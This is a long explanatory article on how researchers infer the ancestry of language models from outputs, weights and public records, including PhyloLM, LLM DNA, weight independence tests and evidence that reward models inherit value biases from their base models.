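The last step turns the distances into a tree. Joining the two closest models, then the next closest, and so on, fails when some models have changed more than others.

Suppose that two companies each fine-tune the same base model. From the first company's version, other developers make models W and X, and from the second company's version they make Y and Z. X and Z go through much more training than W and Y. The distances might be:

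| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| X | 0.6 | – | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | – |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

W and Y are the closest pair, but only because neither has changed much. Joining them would give the wrong tree.

PhyloLM uses neighbour joining, a method that Naruya Saitou and Nei published in 1987. It corrects for uneven change by taking into account how far each model is from all the others. For *n* models, it calculates a score for every pair and joins the pair with the lowest:

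Q(i, j) = (n − 2) × D(i, j) − total(i) − total(j)

For W and X, this is 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 − 2.3 = −2.6. Y and Z also score −2.6, while the other four pairs, including W and Y, score −2.4. With four models, joining W to X leaves Y and Z as the other pair, so the tie doesn't matter.

The method then places a new point, U, where the branches to W and X meet. W's branch is half the distance between W and X, adjusted for the difference between their totals: 0.6 ÷ 2 + (1.5 − 2.3) ÷ 4 = 0.1. That leaves 0.5 for X. Next, U replaces W and X in the table. Its distance to Y is (0.3 + 0.7 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.2, and its distance to Z is (0.6 + 1.0 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Only three points remain, so they can be joined in only one way. Y gets a branch of 0.1, Z gets a branch of 0.4, and a branch of 0.1 connects the two pairs. The tree has the correct shape, and every distance in the table equals the length of the path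 between the two models.

Real distances rarely fit a tree so neatly, but neighbour joining produces a tree from any table of distances. To see how well four models fit a tree, researchers can split them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways and add the two within-pair distances each time. Here the sums are 1.1 for WX and YZ, and 1.3 for each of the other two pairings. On a perfect tree the two larger sums are equal. Dividing the gap between them by the gap between the largest and smallest sums gives a score from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for the worst fit. For PhyloLM's distances, Ritch found an average score of 0.27 among models from one lineage and 0.36 across lineages, so a PhyloLM tree loses some of the information in the distances.

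### The Mistral family and the missing root

Yax and colleagues first tested the method on nine models from the Mistral family, whose creators had documented its lineage. Mistral 7B was the ancestor of all the others, and five of the nine had no descendants in the group. Using only these five and the math prompts, PhyloLM recovered the documented tree. Five models can form 15 different trees, ignoring the position of the root, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but the test covered only one small family.

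With the code prompts, the branches were again correct, but the tree wrongly showed one of Mistral 7B's descendants as the ancestor of the whole family.

Errors like this are easy to make because the distance from W to X is the same as the distance from X to W, so it doesn't show which model came first. Biologists usually find the root by adding a species known to be more distantly related. Another option is to put the root halfway along the longest path in the tree, as *LLM DNA* (2025) does with a different measure of distance. This assumes that all lineages change at about the same rate. In the example above, the longest path runs from X to Z and is 1.0 long, so its midpoint is 0.5 from X, at U. The first company's version would appear to be the ancestor of all four models, when it is the ancestor of only two. Yax and colleagues drew trees without a root for the rest of their study.

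### A tree of 156 models

Yax and colleagues then applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. These included early versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, as well as GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 2 and 3, and Gemini 1.0. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the tree is now mainly useful as a test of the method.

Most of the models grouped by family. The Llama models also separated by version and size, and models usually appeared near their base model. For example, each version of Databricks' assistant Dolly was unusually similar to the same-sized Pythia model it was made from.

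Some results did not match descent. On the code prompts, Falcon 7B appeared closer to Falcon 40B, which its developer had trained from scratch, than to the assistant made from Falcon 7B's weights. Yax and colleagues suspect that the assistant's post-training included a lot of code. Among closed models, versions of GPT-4 from November 2023 onwards resembled each other but were very different from earlier versions. OpenAI may have started from a new base model or changed its post-training, but the outputs alone cannot show which.

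### OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW

The most informative exception involves Meta's OPT, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-RW models. Each organisation started from its own random weights, so the three sets of models have no common ancestor. On the math prompts, however, they mixed together in one part of the tree, and Falcon-RW-1B was the closest of the Falcon models to OPT.

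Yax and colleagues attribute this to training data. All three organisations had used versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models (ada, babbage and curie) were also near this cluster, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trained them on Common Crawl too.

Similar weakness is another possible explanation for this cluster, but it can't be the only one. Falcon-RW-1B scored 25.2% on MMLU, the smallest OPT model 26.0%, and the three GPT-3 models between 23% and 25%. Random guessing gives 25%. Two of the smaller Bloom models did about as poorly on this test, scoring 26.2% and 26.5%, yet the Bloom models formed a clear group of their own elsewhere in the tree. Bloom's developers had trained it on different data, which included text in many languages.

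On the code prompts, Pythia had a separate branch, and OPT looked very different from almost every model except the smaller GPT-3 ones. Falcon-RW-1B still resembled OPT, but less than before. If the models had shared an ancestor, they would probably have been alike on code as well as mathematics, unless later training had removed the similarity. Training on the same web pages but different amounts of code would explain a similarity that is strongest on web text.

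This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody retrained one of the models on different text to see whether it would leave the cluster. Still, shared data is the best available explanation, which makes this a case of shared-source similarity. Such similarity reduces PhyloLM's distance just as copied weights do, so closeness on the tree cannot prove descent by itself.

The same problem would affect a study of values. If OPT and Pythia gave similar answers to moral questions, a researcher who took PhyloLM's tree as a record of descent might conclude that both had inherited those answers from a common ancestor, though no such ancestor existed. The tree would still be right that the two models are not independent of each other.

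### Predicting test scores

Yax and colleagues also asked whether the distances could predict models' scores on six standard benchmarks. They described each model by its similarity to all the others, reduced these similarities to 15 numbers, and fitted a statistical model that predicts a score from them.

Related models tend to have similar scores, so a prediction for one Llama model could be accurate just because the statistical model had been fitted to the scores of other Llama models. To prevent this, the researchers predicted each family's scores using a statistical model fitted only to the other families. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68 across the six benchmarks and two sets of prompts. With the math prompts, it ranged from 0.43 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, to 0.88 on MMLU.

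Part of this correlation could arise because some families are stronger overall than others. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation within each family, which averaged 0.64. Some families had only five or six models with scores, so their individual correlations are unreliable, but the average suggests that the distances can also help to rank models within a family.

The success of these predictions is also a problem for reconstructing ancestry. They could work for an unfamiliar family only if its strong models resembled strong models from other families. Capable models may converge on the same continuations, or their developers may have used similar data. Either way, the distance depends partly on ability, so two equally capable models may appear more closely related than they are.

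### Living ancestors and chat interfaces

Methods for building evolutionary trees generally assume that the common ancestors are extinct, so they place every species in the data at the tip of a branch and the ancestors at the points where branches meet. A language model's ancestor, however, can still be available. Mistral 7B was still available when Yax and colleagues studied its descendants, and they included it in their large tree, where neighbour joining put it at a tip like any other model.

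This would do little harm if the distances were perfect. If U in the earlier example were an actual model, its branch would have zero length, so it would sit where the branches to W and X meet. But with real distances, an ancestor can look like a sibling or cousin of its own descendants. Yax and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the distances between models rather than treat each fork as a historical event.

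Ritch later tested how often PhyloLM puts ancestors in the right position. If two models descend separately from a third, the distance between the two should be greater than the distance from either one to their ancestor. PhyloLM's distances fit this pattern in 67% of 450 such trios, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Many of the trios came from the same lineages and were not independent, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 27% to 75%.

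Chat interfaces cause a more serious problem. PhyloLM needs the model to continue an exact piece of text, but most commercial models are available only through interfaces that add hidden markers around the user's text. In terms of the analogy, the markers change the gene being tested. The model then treats the text as a message and starts to reply. When Yax and colleagues gave GPT-4 the prompt ending in "2-norm of a ma", it didn't finish the word "matrix". Its first four characters were "To f", apparently the beginning of an explanation.

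The effect was so large that Mistral 7B, when run directly, did not appear close to the same model used through Mistral's chat interface. In a tree of all the models, the chat models ended up together on a single branch, with little of their family structure left. Yax and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately. Only 14 of the 45 closed models could be used in the group that continued text directly.

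Within the chat group, the models still mostly clustered by company. Google's PaLM and Gemini models shared one branch, and Claude models had their own. But some of this clustering may come from the interface or from post-training, because companies may add different markers and each company trains its models to reply in a certain style. PhyloLM's distances are least reliable for chat models, which include most of the assistants whose values people most want to compare.

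### Later uses of the method

Researchers still use PhyloLM to map new models and as a standard for testing other methods. A public version on Hugging Face lets anyone add an open model to a shared map. It uses the math prompts, and its description uses the term "behavioral fingerprint" for the results, which is more modest than "phylogeny".

In November 2026, Ritch ran PhyloLM on 117 newer models with documented ancestry, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. A family was defined as a model and all its documented descendants, and it counted as recovered if a single branch of the tree separated it from all other models. PhyloLM recovered 20 of 49 families, while Ritch's own method, which compares weights, recovered 35.

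PhyloLM did better at the simpler task of distinguishing parent–child pairs from unrelated pairs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs from different developers, it detected 66% of 83 known parent–child pairs. Many of the models were hard to tell apart because 87 of the 117 were versions or derivatives of Qwen, so the results may be less informative about a more varied collection.

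Another of Ritch's comparisons suggests why newer families are difficult. The median PhyloLM distance was 0.25 between a model and its fine-tuned version, 0.78 between unrelated models from the same developer, and 1.16 between unrelated models from different developers. Developers probably reuse training data and post-training methods from one model to the next, which makes their models alike even when each starts from new random weights. The sharing here seems to happen within each developer, whereas the OPT cluster involved data shared across organisations.

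In the seven cases of distillation that Ritch examined, the median PhyloLM distance to the teacher was 0.80 for the original base models and 0.99 for the students, so training on the teacher's answers had not brought the students closer by this measure. The difference means little with so few cases, but it doesn't support the idea that PhyloLM can identify a model's teacher. The first four characters of a continued web page may not reflect what a student learned from a teacher's answers.

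Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used PhyloLM to look for groups of models that make different mistakes, so that one model could catch another's errors. If PhyloLM's distances were useful for this, models that are farther apart should give the same wrong answer less often. Among 30 models on ten sets of benchmark questions, the average correlation between distance and shared wrong answers was 0.02. After Tieman and Markou adjusted for each model's general tendency to share errors with others, it was −0.09, which is in the expected direction but very weak.

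The researchers could access all 30 models only through chat interfaces, so the weak results may reflect that limitation more than any fault in the formula. The distances also depended on the choice of prompts. When Tieman and Markou replaced the 128 math prompts with 100 ordinary chat requests, the new distances had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with the original ones. They had planned to include eight more models, but the providers had already withdrawn them. Once a provider withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can sample its outputs.

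## Testing ancestry with embeddings, weights and public records

PhyloLM uses only the first four characters of each continuation. *LLM DNA*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares whole answers and is much better at recognising related models. But it still relies on outputs, so it can mistake similar behaviour for shared ancestry. Weights and public records provide evidence of ancestry that doesn't depend on how the models behave.

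### Distances between functions

*LLM DNA* treats a language model as a function that takes any text up to some maximum length and gives a score to every possible output. The distance between two models, f and g, is:

d(f, g) = √[Σ μ(x) × ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²]

The sum runs over all texts x. μ(x) is the probability of encountering x, and ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ is the distance between the two models' lists of scores for x. There are too many possible texts to calculate the sum directly.

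A model's "DNA" is a much shorter list of numbers that approximately preserves these distances. For every pair of models, it must satisfy

c₁ × d(f, g) ≤ distance between the two DNAs ≤ c₂ × d(f, g)

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive numbers. Mathematicians call this a bi-Lipschitz condition. The upper limit keeps models that behave alike close together, and the lower limit keeps models that behave differently apart. If c₁ is 0.9 and c₂ is 1.1, two models at a distance of 10 have DNAs between 9 and 11 apart.

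The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984, guarantees that such short lists exist. It implies that K models need a list whose length is at most proportional to

[(c₂ + c₁) ÷ (c₂ − c₁)]² × log K

The required list grows slowly with the number of models, and going from 300 models to 3 million makes it only about 2.6 times as long. Accuracy has a larger effect, because the squared term is 4 if distances may change by 50% but 100 if they may change by only 10%.

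The lemma also provides a way to make the lists by multiplying each model's full list of scores by a table of random numbers. Each resulting number reflects a little of every difference between two models, and with enough numbers the random distortions mostly cancel out.

### From 600 answers to 128 numbers

A procedure called RepTrace puts this into practice:

1. Researchers draw 100 prompts from each of six public test sets, which cover reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge.
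2. The model answers all 600 prompts.
3. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. "Holiday" and "vacation" get similar lists, although they have few letters in common.
4. A program joins the 600 lists end to end. With 4,096 numbers per answer, the largest size tested, this makes about 2.5 million numbers.
5. The program multiplies the long list by a table of random numbers, the same one for every model, to produce 128 numbers.

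The theorem doesn't fully cover this procedure, because it concerns the scores for all possible outputs, whereas RepTrace uses one randomly sampled answer to each of 600 prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on ten maths problems, its DNA moved by 0.69. Fine-tuning on 10,000 problems moved it by only 0.80. Some of the 0.69 shift may be due to random variation in the answers rather than the training.

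### Recognising related models

The researchers applied RepTrace to 305 open models from 153 organisations. They took 83 related pairs from Hugging Face's Model Tree, which records the base models that developers say they used, and added 83 random pairs, which they assumed were unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
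|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that models from one organisation are related | 59% | 76% | 33% | 0.61 |
| PhyloLM | 74% | 74% | 81% | 0.79 |
| LLM DNA, default embedding model | 92% | 90% | 96% | 0.98 |
| LLM DNA, smaller BGE embedding model | 93% | 91% | 98% | 0.99 |
| LLM DNA, default embedding model, random words as prompts | 95% | 93% | 98% | 0.99 |

Precision is the share of pairs labelled as related that really are, and recall is the share of related pairs that the method finds. AUC is the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

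LLM DNA clearly beat PhyloLM, but the test was fairly easy, since two models picked at random from 153 organisations usually have little in common. Among models that shared the Qwen tokenizer, LLM DNA's accuracy fell to 83–87%, compared with 76% for PhyloLM. Each test set had only about 33 pairs, so the small differences between versions of LLM DNA mean little.

The researchers examined pairs that the classifier had labelled as related but the Model Tree did not link. They attribute many of these false positives to gaps in the records. In 12 of the 15 examples they list, both models are Qwen models or derivatives of Qwen, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Models in this family do not necessarily share weights. The other three examples pair models from different developers, such as a small coding model based on Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Similar behaviour seems a likelier explanation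 for these three than a missing record.

### Why similar behaviour can pass for kinship

The researchers also used neighbour joining to build a tree of all 305 models. It runs roughly from older designs such as Google's Flan-T5 to newer ones such as Llama and Qwen, and from Llama 2 to Llama 3. They conclude that the distances "generally recover the actual evolution path". But successive models can become more capable and change style without inheriting weights from their predecessors.

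The definition of LLM DNA makes this problem unavoidable. If two companies with no contact train models that happen to behave almost identically, the behavioural distance between the models might be 0.1. With c₂ = 1.1, their DNAs can then be at most 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.11 apart. A method is therefore more likely to place these unrelated models close together when it fulfils its guarantee well.

Under the paper's "inheritance" theorem, a model derived from another has similar DNA if the two still behave similarly. The proof uses only the similar behaviour, so it applies equally to models with no shared history. The paper also defines "evolution" as any operation that changes a model's behaviour by less than a set amount, explicitly including distillation. Under that definition, if two models behave similarly enough, either could count as having evolved from the other.

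Biological DNA is useful for reconstructing ancestry because it carries much more information than an animal's shape and habits do. It shows that dolphins are more closely related to cows than to sharks. A measure based on how animals swim would group dolphins with sharks, and LLM DNA is more like that measure than like a genome.

The same objection applies to every tree built from outputs. It is circular to infer ancestry from similar answers and then use that ancestry to explain similar answers. Building the tree from maths prompts and comparing the models on moral questions helps, but shared training text or a shared teacher model could still affect both sets of answers.

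In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how large this problem can be. They gave 32 models 250 prompts, mostly about factual knowledge, and looked at the 20 tokens each model ranked highest near its final layer. The similarity between two models was the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either list, averaged over the prompts. They then subtracted the overlap between answers to different prompts, which reflects common vocabulary.

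| Relationship | Pairs | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training text, separate weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same group, different sizes | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| None documented | 418 | 0.17 |

The models in the top row are Pythia models of different sizes. They shared no weights, yet they were as similar to each other as fine-tuned models were to their bases. This result comes from only three pairs, but it also held across organisations. When the researchers compared final outputs, Pythia models had a similarity of 0.43 both to each other and to RWKV models, which are not transformers and which another group had trained on the same text. Models with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

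Similar ability can't easily explain this. After 0.7% of their training, two Pythia models already had a similarity of 0.25, although only 2% of the factual prompts had a correct answer among the top 20 tokens. This is stronger evidence than the cluster of OPT and Pythia models in PhyloLM's tree, because here the models are known to have trained on the same collection of text.

### Distinctive errors

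The best reply to this objection is that some similarities are too arbitrary to arise independently. Scholars who trace the history of handwritten texts rely on this. Two manuscripts that agree where the text makes sense may both be correct, but if they contain the same strange mistake, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied an earlier manuscript that contained it.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Stemma*. They gave a source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in several orders. They looked for wrong answers that the model chose consistently and confidently but an unrelated model rarely chose. They used the 40 best questions as the source's fingerprint, then measured how often other models made the same mistakes.

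On 40 questions chosen for Qwen2.5-7B's distinctive errors, its instruction-tuned version matched 39 of its answers, while the separately developed Qwen3-1.7B matched 10. On 40 random questions, they matched 32 and 21. Across 56 models in seven groups, using distinctive errors instead of random questions raised the AUC for identifying related pairs from 0.75 to 0.97. At a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of unrelated pairs, the method found 88% of related ones.

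Shared errors have to be unusual to be good evidence of common ancestry. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more wrong answers when they have the same developer or base architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. Capable models can therefore converge on the same mistakes.

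Even a very unusual error doesn't prove that two models share weights, because a student model can learn it from a teacher's answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested this with a fingerprint that appears in a model's answers to maths problems. Each student trained on 1,000 of that model's answers. When none of these were about maths, the fingerprint appeared in none of the student's 100 test answers. It appeared in 57 when 50 of the training answers were about maths, and in 93 when 800 were. The students' answers to general instructions never contained it.

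It is less clear whether the naturally occurring errors in *Stemma* would spread as easily. All the distilled models in that study also started from the weights of their group's base model, so the results can't separate errors passed on through distillation from errors inherited with the weights.

*TokenPrint* includes a case in which a model's teacher may have affected its similarity to other models more than its base did. DeepSeek had trained several published Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. For each of five such students, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 other models by similarity. The student's base ranked first for one student and second for the other four. The closest match to the student with 14 billion weights was another student of R1 that had started from a different Qwen model. The two bases came from the same developer, which may also have contributed to the similarity.

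Shared unusual errors are good evidence against independent convergence, but they can't show whether the models got them from common weights, a teacher model or the same training text.

### Comparing weights

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a test that distinguishes copied weights from the other routes. Its null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that two models started from independent random weights. Models trained on the same text still count as independent, as do a teacher and a student that started from separate weights.

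The test relies on the order of units within a layer being arbitrary. For each layer, a program compares the weights of every unit in model A with those of every unit in model B. It then pairs the units one to one to maximize their total similarity. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, unit 1 will usually pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, every possible pairing is equally likely.

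Suppose a layer has four units, and units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of model A pair with units 1, 2, 4 and 3 of model B. The program measures how well the order matches with Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × Σ(difference in position)² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Two units are each one place off, so r = 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 60 = 0.8. Of the 24 possible pairings, one matches perfectly and three give 0.8. The p-value, which is the probability of getting at least this close a match by chance, is therefore 4/24, or about 0.17. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a moderate match is almost impossible by chance. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

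These p-values are valid whatever text the models trained on, provided that training treats all units in a layer alike, as standard methods do. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69, usually with p-values too small for the computer to represent. It also detected that Llemma descends from Llama 2, despite Llemma's further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

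Comparing the models' outputs was unreliable. By that measure, CodeLlama was further from its ancestor, Llama 2, than two independently trained models were.

The researchers also trained two OLMo models on the same text, but with different starting weights and in a different order. The tests showed no sign of shared weights at any of four stages of training. By contrast, Pythia models trained in much the same way had looked like close relatives in *TokenPrint*.

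The weight test also helps check some of *LLM DNA*'s conclusions. Vicuna-7B v1.1 and Orca 2 13B are fine-tuned Llama models whose published descriptions don't specify the version of Llama. *LLM DNA* places them close together and presents this as evidence of a shared lineage. But Zhu and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B v1.1 is independent of Llama 2, while the smaller version of Orca 2 descends from it. If the larger Orca 2 does too, the two models have no weights in common. Zhu and colleagues also found no connection between the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so the path from Llama 2 to Llama 3 in *LLM DNA*'s tree probably reflects successive releases by the same developer rather than copied weights.

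A developer could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units of a copied model, since shuffling doesn't change the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to prevent this. Many models compute two signals for each unit and multiply them. The test matches the units of one model to those of the other, once using each signal, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling moves both signals together, so the matchings still agree. This test lacks an exact mathematical guarantee, but it gave the expected spread of p-values on 141 pairs of independent models. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

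A general resemblance between weights would be less reliable evidence of shared ancestry than a match in the order of their units. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) cites evidence that the weights of models with the same architecture converge towards a common set of patterns, even when the models are trained for different tasks. This convergence wouldn't put thousands of units in the same arbitrary order.

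A positive result doesn't show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. The test would probably also flag two models that developers had trained separately from the same initial random weights, even though neither inherited anything the other had learned.

### Public records

Public records can provide some information about ancestry that the weights don't. A model's Hugging Face page may name its base model, the text used for fine-tuning and any teacher model, and release dates can help show which model came first. When a developer has documented all this, the records are likely to be more informative than any statistical test.

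However, the lineage of models on Hugging Face is largely untracked, according to the *LLM DNA* presentation. The Model Tree contained only 83 related pairs among the 305 models in the study, and it did not include Vicuna or Orca 2. The lack of a link in the Model Tree therefore isn't evidence that two models are independent.

These gaps also affect the evaluation of other methods, because researchers use the records to decide which pairs of models are related. A method that finds an unrecorded relationship is marked wrong, but researchers can't assume that every false positive is an unrecorded relationship. For open models, the weight test can often show whether a pair is related.

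### Testing a suspected parent

When the weights are private, investigators have to return to outputs. They can test whether a model is more similar to its suspected parent than to other plausible models, without building a whole tree. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) do this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* by comparing the next token each model produces after each of thousands of short prompts. They also compare the suspected child with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. They confirm the suspected parent only if its tokens match the child's significantly more often than every control's do.

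Suppose a model agrees with its suspected parent on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 37%. With 500 prompts, this difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.17), but with 3,000 prompts the p-value falls to about 0.008. The test also applies a stricter threshold when there are more controls, because each additional comparison could produce a false positive.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child relationships. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other.

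In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts let the test detect smaller real similarities, some of which were unrelated to descent. A tiny p-value in this test means only that the similarity isn't a sampling accident, whereas in the weight test it is evidence against separate starting weights.

The choice of controls matters too. In the larger collection, precision fell below 10% with only four random controls. A medical model, for example, may seem to descend from another medical model if all the controls are general-purpose. Good controls would include models trained on similar text, but investigators often don't know a model's training text.

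### What outsiders can learn about closed models

The chat interfaces of most closed models, which make PhyloLM unreliable, also cause problems for provenance tests. Zhang and colleagues compared *Stemma* with the earlier method from Nikolić and colleagues. The earlier method's AUC was 0.99 when all models received plain text, but fell to 0.56, barely better than guessing, when each model used its usual format, which for most was a chat format. *Stemma* scored 0.97 in both settings, probably because a model's choice among four options depends less on the format than its next word does.

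*Stemma* needs the source model's probabilities for each option but only ordinary answers from the suspected descendant, so an outsider can test whether a closed assistant descends from a particular open model. If both models are closed, the outsider usually can't build the fingerprint without help from one of the companies. LLM DNA can work with only text from both models, but from text alone it can show only that they behave alike.

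Nobody knows how accurate these methods are for the largest closed models. The *Stemma* study covered open models with up to 14 billion weights, most of them only lightly modified. A closed model may have had far more post-training, which could hide its ancestry, and its developer could change its answers to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the only evidence in a dispute.

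Stronger evidence would require companies to cooperate. Two companies could, for example, give a trusted auditor confidential access to their weights, and the auditor could publish only the result of the independence test. Without such cooperation, similarity between two closed models does not establish whether they share ancestry.

### When a tree becomes a network

Even with perfect information, the ancestry of models wouldn't always form a tree, because a merged model has at least two parents and a distilled model may have a base model and several teachers. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) examines LIMO-v2, which learned reasoning from several teachers, and finds that the teachers influenced it to different degrees.

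Historians of language have the same difficulty with trees, because languages borrow words from neighbours as well as inheriting them. Language Log's *Radial dendrograms* makes this point about a 2023 tree of language models and mentions an alternative called NeighborNet. Where the distances support two conflicting groupings, NeighborNet draws a box to show both.

Ritch used a score based on the four-point condition to measure how well PhyloLM's distances fit a tree. Any four models can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two within-pair distances. The distances fit a tree exactly if, for every set of four models, the two largest of these three sums are equal.

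For example, suppose that A and B are fine-tuned versions of a base model, O. Each differs from O in ten traits, and no trait has changed in both. A fourth model, M, has all 20 changes because a developer merged A and B. If distance is the number of traits that differ, the sums are:

| Pairs | M is a merger of A and B | M descends only from A |
|---|---|---|
| O–A and B–M | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
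| O–B and A–M | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| O–M and A–B | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 20 = 40 |

In the last column, M is instead a fine-tuned version of A with ten new changes. The two largest sums are then equal, so a tree fits perfectly. For the merger, the largest sum is 40 and the other two are 20, which is the worst possible fit. M is equally close to both parents, and any tree must misrepresent at least one of these distances.

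The condition can detect such a conflict but can't identify its cause. M would have the same distances if a developer had made it by fine-tuning A on B's answers and it had picked up B's ten changes that way, or if it had descended from A and developed those changes independently under similar training. Random measurement errors can also break the condition. A perfect fit doesn't prove descent either, because the distances between models that merely behave alike can also fit a tree.

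To find out what caused a conflict, researchers need evidence about how M was made. They can usually use weights to distinguish merging from training on outputs, but here A and B share a base, so the independence test would link M to both in either case. Researchers would have to compare how each model's weights differ from O's, or consult the developer's records.

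## Evidence that models inherit values from their base models

Researchers can test whether a model inherited a value by looking for that value in the base model or by giving different base models the same further training. One study of reward models did both and provides the most direct evidence so far that models inherit values from their base models.

### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

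In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the language model a reward model starts from affects which values the reward model favours. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. Its purpose is to represent people's preferences, so ideally the choice of starting model wouldn't affect its values.

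Some of the same researchers had noticed the effect a year earlier. They had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

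The 2026 study again used ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The researchers reworded the question to make 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary on every prompt would have taken too much computing, so they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One covers agency, which means pursuing individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which means relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The other covers five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

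With a prompt about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma ones did. With a prompt about the worst thing, both differences reversed. This matters because a model that simply gave high scores to words like "love" would do so with either prompt.

The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages, in standard deviations) between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a rank drawn at random from the favoured side would be better than one from the other side about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Both families also gave communion words high scores. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma reward models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama ones.

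The results for the moral concerns were less clear. When prompts asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the difference in care reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference went the same way for both kinds of prompt, so it may reflect a preference for certain words more than a value.

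The ten reward models also amount to fewer than ten independent cases, because they descend from only two families of base models, Gemma and Llama. Three of the four Gemma reward models had 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have contributed to the difference.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues next looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They calculated the probability that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, would answer the 54 prompts with each of 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. When the prompts asked for the best thing, Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they asked for the worst thing. Both the assistant and pretrained versions showed this pattern, so the difference existed before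 either company's post-training.

The researchers also searched for the largest differences between the two models without deciding in advance which words to look at. Their method starts from the standard theory of training with a reward model, in which a model p becomes a new model q:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(β × r(y))

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the reward changes the model. Taking logarithms shows that the reward equals log q(y) − log p(y), apart from a constant and a scale factor. Researchers can therefore calculate the reward that would turn any model into any other, even if nobody trained one from the other.

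The raw difference is misleading for answers that neither model would give. Suppose Gemma gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The difference in logarithms is 6.9. For a word that Gemma chooses 20% of the time and Llama 50%, it is only 0.9. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the word's average probability in the two models:

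score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The stray symbol's score falls almost to zero, and the word's score is 0.35 × 0.92, or about 0.32. To check the method, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared this version with the original, using the same chat format as in training, the ten words had the ten highest scores.

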